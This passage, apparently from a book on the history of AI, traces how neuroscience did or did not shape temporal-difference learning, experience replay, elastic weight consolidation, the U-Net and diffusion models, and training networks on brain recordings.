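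Barto agrees about the biology. He wrote that the theory developed in "total absence of any knowledge about how dopamine-producing neurons behave". But several researchers say that work on animal behaviour did influence it. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), called the development of TD methods "inextricably intertwined" with conditioning research, and pointed to second-order conditioning in particular. Schultz and colleagues also wrote that data on animal behaviour had originally inspired the algorithm. Gershman himself, with Bence Ölveczky in *The neurobiology of deep reinforcement learning*, had credited the animal behaviour literature with inspiring AI's pioneers. Sutton and Barto, in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987), called their own approach a "confluence of psychological and engineering constraints".

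Gershman's comparison of dates is weaker than it looks, because Sutton's 1988 paper lists the 1981 model among the TD methods. The 1981 model neuron already learned from the change between successive predictions, but it combined reward and prediction in one output, so the end of a reward could register as a loss. The later version specified that the agent should predict the sum of future rewards, and the formula for δ follows from that definition. The conditioning experiments therefore contributed more than Gershman allows, because they helped suggest the form of the rule that the engineering analysis later corrected.

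The rest of the disagreement is mostly about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues explicitly include psychology. But conditioning experiments measure what animals do, and a psychologist can run them without looking inside a brain. If brain research means only the study of brains, its main contribution to the original algorithm was Klopf's speculation that neurons seek pleasure. That speculation started the project, but Sutton's TD method does not depend on it.

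AI researchers had also come close to TD learning by other routes. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that adjusted its score for each position towards its score for a later one. He did not mention animal learning, and seems to have started from Claude Shannon's suggestions about computer chess. In 1977 Ian Witten published what may be the earliest true TD rule, for an automatic controller. The mathematics of values goes back to Richard Bellman's work on control problems in the 1950s. Sutton and Barto discovered most of these connections only after they had started their own work.

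Someone would probably have developed TD learning even without the conditioning experiments, perhaps by the mid-1990s, though this is only a rough estimate. Samuel's idea attracted little follow-up for more than a decade and few people noticed Witten's, so the method may have needed people with a reason to persist when the rest of AI had lost interest. Sutton and Barto's reason came from animal psychology.

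The dopamine recordings came too late to shape the algorithm, but they may have affected how much people invested in it. Demis Hassabis and colleagues argue that when neuroscientists find a known algorithm in the brain, AI researchers have a reason to put more effort into it. Hassabis, a neuroscientist by training, had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, and the company invested heavily in reinforcement learning. By 2015 its program DQN had learned to play dozens of Atari games using TD errors and experience replay, which stores past events and trains the program on them again. In 2016 its AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Nobody knows whether DeepMind would have invested less without the dopamine findings, and TD-Gammon was already a good argument for the same approach.

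### Distributional reinforcement learning

A later idea clearly passed from AI to neuroscience. An ordinary TD method learns only the average future reward for each state. If an action earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, the method predicts 5, a reward that never occurs. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind built a program that learned the whole distribution instead, by dividing the range of total future reward into 51 levels and estimating the probability of each. Over 57 Atari games, its median score was 178% of a human player's, compared with 79% for DQN.

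A related version uses many predictors that differ in how strongly they respond to positive and negative errors. Suppose one predictor moves three times as far after a positive error as after a negative error of the same size. If rewards of 0 and 10 are equally likely, its prediction V settles where the upward and downward pulls balance, at 3 × (10 − V) = V, so V is 7.5. A predictor with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, and an unbiased one at 5. Together, these predictions describe the spread of rewards.

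Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind then worked with Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard to see whether dopamine neurons differ in the same way. They reanalysed recordings from mice that had received drops of liquid in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. A dopamine neuron should fire less than usual after a drop that is smaller than predicted and more after one that is larger. If all the neurons shared one prediction, they would all switch from firing less to firing more at the same drop size.

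The 40 neurons in this test switched at different drop sizes. Those with higher switching points tended to react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory predicts. The team could roughly reconstruct the spread of drop sizes from the neurons' responses. In another task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Some neurons responded to the 50% smell almost as they did to the 90% one, and others almost as they did to the 10% one.

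When the results appeared in *Nature* in January 2020, MIT Technology Review's *An algorithm that learns through rewards may show how our brain does* called the support initial. Differences between neurons could have other causes, and 40 cells is a small sample. The case has since strengthened. In 2025 Uchida's laboratory reported that in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, one class of neurons mainly represents the upper end of the range of possible rewards and another the lower end.

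DeepMind's researchers designed the 2017 program to play games better, and their work later led to a theory of the brain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) recommended using AI methods more often as a source of hypotheses about how the brain learns and makes decisions.

### Training language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models after the models have learned to predict text. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the second model's scores serve as rewards. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers also train models on longer tasks, such as repairing software, and reward them if the result passes its tests.

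Some of these methods still use TD errors. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, a critic, usually another large network, estimates the expected reward at each point in an answer. PPO usually scores each word or part of a word by a weighted sum of the TD errors from that point on, δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ and so on, where λ (lambda) controls how quickly later errors lose weight. If γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point. Sutton used the same cancellation in 1988 to connect TD learning with conventional methods.

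Many newer methods have no critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If two of four answers are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely. This raised the score of an experimental version of R1 on a difficult US mathematics contest from 15.6% to over 70%.

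GRPO does not estimate the value of a half-finished answer, so it has no TD error. This saves the memory and computing power that a critic would need, and avoids a difficult prediction, since it's hard to tell halfway through a proof whether it will succeed. Developers of other open models soon adopted GRPO or close variants of it, and such methods remained common in 2026. Some developers still use critics. In April 2025, researchers at ByteDance reported better results on the same contest with a critic than with their own earlier critic-free method. Developers also have reason to use a critic for long tasks, because it's hard to tell from a single reward after hundreds of actions which of them helped. The leading US companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to know which approach they use for their best models.

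GRPO compares a reward with an average, which looks like the surprise term in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but the justification is statistical. In 1992 Ronald Williams showed that subtracting a suitable baseline from the reward leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. A well-chosen baseline also makes learning less noisy, and a group's average score takes little computation.

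## Amnesia, memory replay and learning in artificial agents

DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, learned from stored records of its earlier play. Its developers compared this store to the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain that mammals need to form new memories of events. The best-known evidence for that role came from an operation to treat epilepsy.

### Patient H.M.

Henry Molaison, whom doctors called H.M. in print to protect his privacy, had minor seizures from the age of 10 and major ones from 16, and heavy medication did not control them. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, the parts of the brain behind the temples. The seizures became less frequent, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events.

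*Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported tests of nine patients who had had similar operations, eight of them for psychosis. Memory was impaired whenever the surgery reached far enough back to damage the hippocampus, and the impairment seemed worse when Scoville had removed more of the hippocampus. Scoville and Milner estimated that the most radical operations had destroyed its front two-thirds on both sides. Brain scans of H.M. in the 1990s showed a smaller loss.

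H.M. still remembered events from more than 19 months before the operation, according to *Memory and the Medial Temporal Lobe*, a commentary on the 1957 paper. This suggested that the brain needs the hippocampus to make new memories but keeps old ones elsewhere, probably in the cortex. H.M. could also learn skills. In 1962 Brenda Milner, the psychologist who had tested him, reported that over three days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having done it before.

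Scoville had also removed the amygdala and other nearby tissue, so H.M.'s case could not show how much of his memory loss was due to the hippocampus. People with damage only to the hippocampus also have trouble forming new memories, but less than he did.

### Replay in rats

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat runs along a track, these place cells fire one after another, so a researcher who records enough of them can tell where the rat is.

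In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported on recordings of dozens of place cells at once in rats. Cells that had fired together while the rats ran on a track were more likely to fire together in the sleep afterwards than in the sleep before. Two years later McNaughton and William Skaggs reported that the cells also tended to fire in the same order during sleep. Researchers later found this replay in rats that were awake but resting, sometimes in reverse order and usually much faster than during the original run.

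Replay seems to help rats learn. In 2009 a group in Paris used brief electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of activity in which replay occurs, and the rats took longer to learn a maze. Hassabis and colleagues noted in their 2017 review that replay also seems to favour events that led to large rewards.

### A fast store and a slow learner

One explanation of why brains replay memories came partly from a fault in artificial neural networks. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums that included a 1, such as 1 + 4, until it got them all right. They then trained it on sums that included a 2, and it soon got almost all of the first set wrong. This fault, called catastrophic forgetting, occurs because both tasks use the same weights, and training on the second task adjusts them only to reduce errors on that task.

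In 1995 McNaughton, James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids this problem by having two learning systems. In this theory, called complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores an event after a single exposure, while the cortex changes its synapses slowly and learns patterns that hold across many events. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex many times, interleaved with other memories, so the cortex can learn them without losing what it already stores. The theory also explains why H.M. lost some memories from before his operation: his cortex had not finished learning them from his hippocampus.

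In one experiment, researchers took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals and trained it only on facts about penguins, which are birds that swim and can't fly. This damaged what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old examples, the network learned about penguins more slowly but kept its earlier knowledge.

So the theory that DeepMind later cited as a source from neuroscience had itself drawn on experiments with artificial networks.

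### How experience replay works

DQN's network takes in the last four frames of a game and estimates the total future reward for each possible joystick action. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take the action with the highest estimate or, some of the time, a random one, so that the agent keeps exploring.
2. Store a record of what happened: the frames before the action, the action, the reward and the frames after it. The memory covers the latest million frames, and new records replace the oldest.
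3. Draw 32 records at random from the memory.
4. For each record, calculate a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next.
5. Use backpropagation to move the network's estimate towards the target.

Suppose a stored action earned 1 point, the network's estimate for it is 2, the best next action has a value of 1.5, and the discount factor is 0.99. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the estimate is 0.485 below the target. This gap is a form of the temporal-difference (TD) error.

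Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used this procedure in the first version of the program, which played seven games, and gave three reasons for it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network can learn from each experience many times. Random sampling avoids training on a run of almost identical successive frames. Random sampling also prevents a feedback loop in which an agent that currently prefers to move left sees mostly the left side of the screen, and so trains mostly on that.

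The 2015 version beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games, according to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015). This version added a second copy of the network to calculate the targets, which stays frozen for thousands of steps at a time so that the targets don't shift with every update. DeepMind's researchers also trained versions without replay, without the frozen copy, and without either. The table gives the scores as Brunskill (2022) reproduced them in *Lecture 6* of her Stanford course on reinforcement learning.

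| Game | Neither | Frozen copy only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

With the frozen copy in place, adding replay multiplied the score by about 30 in Breakout and by 2.5 to 7 in the other games. Replay helped more than the frozen copy in every game except Seaquest.

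### Where DeepMind got the idea

Kumaran and Hassabis called experience replay "neurobiologically inspired" and likened it to the reactivation of recent experiences in the hippocampus. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues went further and wrote that theories of how the brain's memory systems interact had "directly inspired" the method.

Experience replay is older than the 1995 theory. In *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1991), Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also worked with robots, listed it among three ways to speed up reinforcement learning. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, explained that ordinary agents use each experience once and throw it away. He thought this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a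 robot, are expensive to repeat.

He tested the method on a simulated creature that had to find food while avoiding obstacles and moving enemies. The agent kept its latest 100 runs and replayed them from end to beginning, so that information about a reward would reach the earlier steps sooner. Replay sped up learning considerably. It also worked better than having the agent learn a model of its surroundings and plan with it, because a good model took time to learn.

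None of the 30 references in Lin's paper is about the hippocampus or animal memory. One is a chapter by Barto, Sutton and Christopher Watkins in a book called *Learning and Computational Neuroscience*, but it is about sequential decisions. The paper's closest link to psychology is its discussion of a related method, Sutton's program Dyna, which learned from hypothetical experiences. Hassabis and colleagues trace Dyna to a 1943 theory that people reason with mental models.

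The 2013 Atari paper supports crediting Lin with the idea of replay. Mnih and colleagues cited his work and justified replay entirely on engineering grounds, and neither Hassabis nor Kumaran was an author. Hassabis ran the company and may well have talked about the hippocampus with the team, but the biological explanation appeared in print only after the method had worked.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a later version of DQN that draws records with large TD errors more often. It beat DQN with random draws on 41 of 49 games. Hassabis and colleagues compared this method to the way hippocampal replay favours rewarding events. Mnih and colleagues had already suggested a similar method in 2013, based on an existing planning algorithm.

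The Atari agent would therefore almost certainly have used replay at about the same time even if nobody had ever recorded from a rat's hippocampus. Neuroscience has a better claim to have inspired episodic control, a method from 2016. An agent with episodic control stores the best result that followed each action in each situation. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar earlier ones, averages their results for each action and picks the action with the highest average. Neuroscientists had argued in 2007 that the hippocampus might guide behaviour in this way, and that this would help most when an animal has little experience. DeepMind's episodic control agents learned much faster than DQN-like agents early in training, as the theory predicted.

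### Protecting important weights

DQN learned each game separately. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues wanted a single network to learn several games in turn. They judged it impractical to replay records of every earlier task, because the memory needed would grow with the number of tasks, so they turned to research on synapses instead.

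When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen, and the small bumps on the dendrites where those synapses sit get bigger. The enlarged bumps last for months, even while the mouse learns other things. If researchers erase them, the mouse loses the skill. This suggests that the brain protects old skills by making certain synapses harder to change.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same for an artificial network. After training on task A, the program estimates how much each weight matters to that task. It then trains on task B, with a penalty for moving the important weights:

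error = error on B + Σ (λ/2) · *F*ᵢ · (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

Here *w*ᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after task A, *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. Each penalty acts like a spring that pulls a weight back toward its old value, and more important weights have stiffer springs.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after task A, and only the first matters to A. Task B requires them to add up to 4, and its error is the square of the shortfall. The table shows the weights after training on B if λ*F* is 20 for an important weight and 0.2 for an unimportant one.

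| Method | First weight | Second weight | Sum (target 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Stiff springs on both weights | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.33 |
| EWC | 1.02 | 2.80 | 3.82 |

Without a penalty on changing its weights, a network that has learned task A forgets it while learning task B. If the penalty is equal for all weights, the network remembers A but hardly learns B. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets it learn most of B by changing the weight that A doesn't depend on.

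Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits, where each new task scrambled the pixels differently. Earlier methods had handled at most two such tasks, but with EWC the error rate rose only modestly over a longer series. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). Ordinary training never brought the total score above 1. Agents with EWC learned several games, but they scored less than ten separate DQNs would have. One likely reason is that EWC underestimated how much some weights mattered. The agents also kept a short-term replay memory for each game, so EWC had not replaced replay entirely.

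EWC has a stronger link to neuroscience than experience replay does, because the researchers cited the mouse experiments when they introduced it. But its penalty also follows from Bayes' rule if the result of task A serves as the starting assumption for task B, and the paper credits a 2002 method that had already used a similar penalty in small networks. So someone would probably have reached EWC within a few years without the synapse research.

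### Continual learning in large models

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning without losing old skills. A 2021 review, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks*, described EWC as promising but its wider usefulness as unsettled. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiments and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly slows learning on new tasks. The networks in these experiments are very small by current standards.

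Large language models mostly avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old learning during new training, because developers shuffle the training text and stop changing the weights before release. After release, a model can store notes or look things up, but it doesn't learn the way a person does. Some new companies promise to change this with designs based on the brain.

When developers train an existing model further, many mix some of the old data in with the new, which is a simple form of replay. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT after reinforcement learning made it worse at some older tasks. In 2024 researchers in Montreal found that a mix with 5% old text was enough when the new text was similar to the old, though they used 25% when they added a new language. The storage problem that Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw in replay matters little here, since developers usually still have the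 old text. Mixing old and new examples is also such an obvious remedy that it owes little to research on the hippocampus.

EWC is much rarer in large models. It stores two extra numbers for every weight, the old value and the importance, which takes a lot of memory for a model with a trillion weights. In 2025 a Lithuanian team used it while training a Google model with 2 billion weights on Lithuanian, and reported less forgetting. No leading developer is known to use it for its main models.

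### From the memory clinic to DeepMind

Before he co-founded DeepMind, Demis Hassabis studied amnesia at University College London. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, and ten healthy people, to imagine scenes such as a beach or a museum. They scored the richness of each description from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1.

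The patients' scenes were also fragmented. They mentioned fewer than half as many spatial details as the healthy group, and often described separate images instead of a whole scene. Only one patient tried working from pictures, sounds and smells, and these did not help. Another patient did as well as the healthy volunteers, for reasons that remain unclear.

The result counts against a simple version of the idea that the hippocampus only passes memories on to the cortex. The patients' cortex still held plenty of general knowledge about beaches, so on that view they should have been able to imagine one. Hassabis and his co-authors suggested that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting that holds a scene together, whether remembered or invented.

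Two of the people who ran this experiment, Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, went on to DeepMind, though no part of DQN came from the experiment. Both co-wrote the 2015 Atari paper and the EWC paper. Hassabis had met Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, at a computational neuroscience unit in London. EWC is the clearest sign that neuroscience training mattered, since a team without neuroscientists would have been less likely to look for an answer in mouse synapses.

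Hassabis designed video games before his doctorate and has said he studied the brain partly to find ideas for AI. The research he joined was about memory and amnesia, so DeepMind's gains from it were still a spillover, even though he had hoped for them all along.

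## Brain-tissue images and the U-Net

The U-Net is a convolutional network that labels every pixel of an image. Researchers at the University of Freiburg designed it in 2015 for microscope images, including some of slices of a fly's nervous system. By the early 2020s, most leading AI image generators were built around one. Its designers took a practical problem and a set of labelled test images from neuroscience, rather than a theory of the brain.

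### Tracing neurons through slices

To map the wiring of brain tissue, researchers often cut it into slices about 50 nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A branch of a neuron appears in a slice as a small patch surrounded by a dark line, the cell's membrane. Someone then has to follow that patch from slice to slice through the whole stack.

People can do this by eye, but very slowly. The first connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons, took almost 15 years, according to *U-RISC*, a paper on a more recent set of electron microscope images. Arganda-Carreras, Turaga and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics*, cite a project that spent 20,000 hours of labour on about 1,000 neurons from a mouse's retina. The tissue was only a tenth of a millimetre on each side, and the work would have taken 10 to 100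 times as long if software had not already done most of the tracing.

The software has to find the membranes that separate one cell from another. Lee, Turner and colleagues (2019) explain why this is hard in *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images*. Structures inside a neuron, such as mitochondria, have membranes of their own that the program must ignore. Uneven staining makes some cell borders fade out, and the neurons' branches are thin and tightly intertwined. Missing even one pixel of a border can merge two neurons into one on the map, and drawing a false border splits one neuron into two.

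### The 2012 contest

In October 2011 Arganda-Carreras and colleagues launched a public contest on this problem, linked to the 2012 International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI). Until then, most people working on it collaborated directly with the neuroscientists who took the images, and the organisers wanted to attract outsiders.

The tissue came from the ventral nerve cord of a fruit fly larva, roughly the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Entrants received 30 consecutive images of 512 by 512 pixels, on which an expert had marked the cell borders by hand. They had to find the borders in 30 more images, and the organisers kept the answers secret. Each set of 30 images covered a block of tissue measuring 2 by 2 by 1.5 micrometres.

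Thirteen teams had entered by the deadline in March 2012. The main score measured how well a program agreed with the human experts on which pairs of pixels belonged to the same cell, with 1 as a perfect score. The first entry scored 0.854 and the winner 0.944. One of the two experts who marked the test images scored 0.971 against their final agreed version.

The winners came from IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, and had never worked with electron microscope images. Cireşan, Giusti and colleagues described their method later that year in *Deep Neural Networks Segment Neuronal Membranes in Electron Microscopy Images*. To classify one pixel, they cut out a square window around it, 65 or 95 pixels wide, and a convolutional network estimated the probability that the pixel was part of a membrane. They repeated this for every pixel and averaged the results of four networks. The 30 labelled images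 were enough because they provided 3 million training examples, with about 50,000 membrane pixels and an equal number of other pixels from each image.

Most of the rival methods known to the organisers relied on hand-designed features. Some researchers had used convolutional networks to find neurons' borders since 2007, but others in the field were sceptical. Arganda-Carreras and colleagues think the contest may have been what changed their minds. It ended several months before the 2012 ImageNet result had a similar effect on the rest of computer vision.

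### How the U-Net works

Cireşan's method was slow because neighbouring windows overlapped almost completely, so the network repeated nearly all of its computation for each pixel. The window size was also a compromise. A larger window made it easier to tell whether a line was a cell border or part of a mitochondrion, but it needed more pooling, which blurred the line's exact position.

Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, avoided both problems with a network that labels a whole image, or a large tile of one, in a single run:

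1. The contracting path applies two convolutions with 3 by 3 filters, then uses max-pooling to halve the width and height of the feature maps. It does this four times. The number of feature maps doubles each time, so the network loses detail about position but can represent more kinds of pattern, each covering a wider area.
2. The expanding path reverses this. It doubles the width and height four times and halves the number of feature maps each time.
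3. At each size, a skip connection copies the feature maps from the contracting path and places them alongside the enlarged ones. Two more convolutions combine them.
4. A final layer converts the 64 numbers at each pixel into one score for each possible label, such as "cell" or "membrane".

The skip connections matter because pooling loses exact positions. Suppose a row of eight pixels has a dark line at the fourth pixel, which is a cell border, and another at the seventh, which belongs to a mitochondrion. The deeper layers cover enough of the image to tell the lines apart, but pooling has merged the pixels into pairs, so these layers can only narrow the border's position to the third or fourth pixel.

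| Information | Pixels 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Lines, from the skip connection | 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Cell border, from the deeper layers | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Where both are 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |

A real network learns how to combine the two from examples and is not limited to such a simple rule.

Thirty images are very few for a network of this size, so Ronneberger and colleagues relied heavily on data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering the existing ones. They moved the points of a coarse 3 by 3 grid by random distances, typically about 10 pixels, and smoothly stretched the image to match the moved points. The distorted images still looked realistic because real tissue also bends and stretches. They could distort the hand-drawn labels in the same way.

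The U-Net's training also gives more weight to errors in the narrow gaps between touching cells. The extra weight for a background pixel is 10 · exp(−(*d*₁ + *d*₂)² / 2σ²), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances to the two nearest cells and σ is about 5 pixels. A pixel 1 pixel away from both cells gets an extra weight of about 9.2, while one 10 pixels from both gets almost none.

Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor, and the trained network could label a 512 by 512 pixel image in less than a second. Cireşan's group had needed 10 to 30 minutes on four older processors to label the 30 test images.

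The contest had stayed open, and the table shows selected scores from March 2015. The Rand error, like the main score in 2012, is based on pairs of pixels. The warping error reflects how many neurons a program wrongly splits or merges. Lower scores are better for both.

| Entry | Warping error (millionths) | Rand error |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 0.0021 |
| U-Net | 353 | 0.0382 |
| DIVE-SCI | 355 | 0.0305 |
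| Cireşan and colleagues | 420 | 0.0504 |
| IDSIA-SCI | 653 | 0.0189 |

The U-Net's warping error was 16% lower than that of Cireşan's network, and its Rand error was 24% lower. It barely beat DIVE-SCI on warping error, and two entries had lower Rand errors. According to Ronneberger and colleagues, those two had refined the output of Cireşan's network with methods specific to this dataset. Small differences in these scores are hard to interpret. The organisers found that most of the progress between the 2012 workshop and late 2013 came from drawing borders at a width that suited the scoring, and that the best programs were already close to the limit set by disagreement between human experts.

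The U-Net's advantage was much clearer in a separate contest that used images from ordinary light microscopes. Each program's score was the area where its outline of a cell overlapped the correct one, divided by the total area the two covered. On cells from a human brain tumour, with 35 partly labelled training images, the U-Net scored 92% and the runner-up 83%. On HeLa cells, which come from a cervical cancer, with 20 such images, the U-Net scored 77.5% and the runner-up 46%.

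Neuroscientists soon adopted the design. By 2019, the best programs for finding neurons' borders were U-Nets or variants, according to Lee and colleagues.

### From labelling pixels to making pictures

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into real images, and a network learns to predict the noise:

noisy pixel = √*a* · original pixel + √(1 − *a*) · noise

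Here *a* falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over many steps, until only noise is left. Suppose *a* is 0.64, a pixel has the value 0.5 and the random noise is 1. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, its squared error is 0.01. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

The idea behind diffusion models came from the physics of how particles spread out, and researchers first applied it to AI in 2015. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first to get high-quality images from it. They used a U-Net to predict the noise in an image, and ran the same network at each of 1,000 steps with the step number as an extra input. They also added a few attention layers, which let distant parts of the image affect each other.

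A network for labelling pixels suits noise prediction because it produces an output for every pixel in the input. Predicting noise also requires both the wider context and the fine detail that the U-Net combines. To tell whether a bright speck is noise or the glint in an eye, the network must process enough of the picture to detect a face. It also needs fine detail because the noise differs from one pixel to the next. The skip connections restore this detail after pooling removes it.

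In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues greatly reduced the computation the method needs. They first trained a separate network to compress images, then ran the diffusion process on the compressed versions. In a typical setup, an image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours becomes a grid of 32 by 32 points with four numbers each, which is 48 times smaller. They kept the U-Net, which they considered well suited to data with a spatial layout, and added layers that let a text prompt guide the image.

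Stable Diffusion, a free image generator released in 2022, uses this design. Its U-Net has about 860 million weights, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026). *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how early video generators added time to the U-Net as a third dimension.

### How far transformers have replaced it

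In 2022 William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer that works on patches of the compressed image. Their diffusion transformer matched or beat the best U-Nets. It is also easier to enlarge, because developers can add layers or make them wider, whereas in a U-Net many design choices affect one another. According to Buchanan and colleagues, a built-in preference for nearby pixels is also less useful on large datasets, as it is in image recognition.

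The move from U-Nets to transformers took several years. The developers of the Russian image generator Kandinsky 3.0 still chose a U-Net after about 500 experiments with different designs, according to the *Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report* (2023). Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, both announced in early 2024, use transformers. By late 2025, *oboro*, a paper on an image generator trained on limited data, described this move as the main trend.

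By 2026, most large new image and video generators with public designs used transformers. U-Nets remain in the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and in tools built for them. They are also part of diffusion models that fill in missing or damaged parts of medical scans, as *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes.

Some transformers also keep part of the U-Net's design. One, U-ViT, has long skip connections between its early and late layers, which make training more stable, according to *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (Fuest, Ma and colleagues, 2024).

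### Without the fly images

The U-Net came out of biomedical imaging in general, and brain mapping was only one of the uses its designers had in mind. They worked partly at a centre for research on biological signalling, and two of their three test datasets had nothing to do with neural wiring. The U-Net beat its competitors by the widest margins on those two, so Ronneberger's group would probably have published much the same network in 2015 without the fly images.

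Much of the design also came from work on ordinary photographs. Ronneberger and colleagues based the U-Net on the fully convolutional network, which Jonathan Long, Evan Shelhamer and Trevor Darrell described in 2014. That network already enlarged coarse feature maps and combined them with finer ones from earlier layers. The U-Net's main change was to give the expanding path many more feature maps, which made it almost a mirror image of the contracting path.

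Other groups were working on similar designs. In 2015 a team in Cambridge built SegNet, an encoder-decoder network (one that shrinks an image and then enlarges it) for labelling street scenes. Its decoder reused the positions that max-pooling had picked out, which is another way to recover lost detail. In 2014 the Finnish researcher Harri Valpola had described the ladder network, which connects each level of its encoder to its decoder and learns by removing noise.

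The link from the U-Net to diffusion models is also less direct than the name suggests. Ho and colleagues based their network on *PixelCNN++*, which Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built at OpenAI to generate images pixel by pixel. Salimans and colleagues wrote that its structure resembled both the U-Net and an image generator from 2016. They said they used skip connections to recover information lost in shrinking the image, and the network failed to train without them. That failure would have given engineers good reason to add such connections even if they had never heard of the U-Net.

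A rival method that also generated images by removing noise used RefineNet, another encoder-decoder network, originally designed for labelling photographs. Ho and colleagues got much better images and listed the U-Net among the reasons, but they also changed several other things, so the comparison does not show how much the U-Net contributed. Even if RefineNet was worse, developers had several similar designs to try. Diffusion models would probably have arrived at about the same time without the fly images, and probably no more than a few months later without the U-Net itself.

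## Training AI models on brain recordings

The U-Net learned from pictures of dead tissue. Other researchers have trained artificial networks on the activity of living brains, hoping the networks would learn to do some of the things brains do well, such as recognising a dog in a grainy photograph.

The usual method adds a second term to the error that training reduces:

L = L_task + λ · L_brain

L_task measures the network's errors on its ordinary task, such as naming the object in an image. L_brain measures how much the network's internal activity differs from recordings of a brain that received the same images, sounds or words. λ sets the weight of L_brain relative to L_task. A close match is often called "brain alignment" in this field, a term unrelated to whether an AI system's goals match what people want.

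### How to measure a match

A network's units don't correspond one to one to neurons, so many researchers compare the two using a similarity matrix, a table of how alike the responses to each pair of images are. Suppose image A changes the firing of three neurons from their average rates by 1, 2 and −2, image B by 2, 1 and −2, and image C by −2, 2 and 1. For A and B, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each list has a length of 3 (the square root of 1 + 4 + 4), and dividing 8 by 3 × 3 gives a similarity of 0.89. For A and C, the sum is −2 + 4 − 2 = 0, so those responses are unrelated. The size of the table depends only on the number of images, so a network with thousands of units produces a table of the same size, and training can make it more like the brain's.

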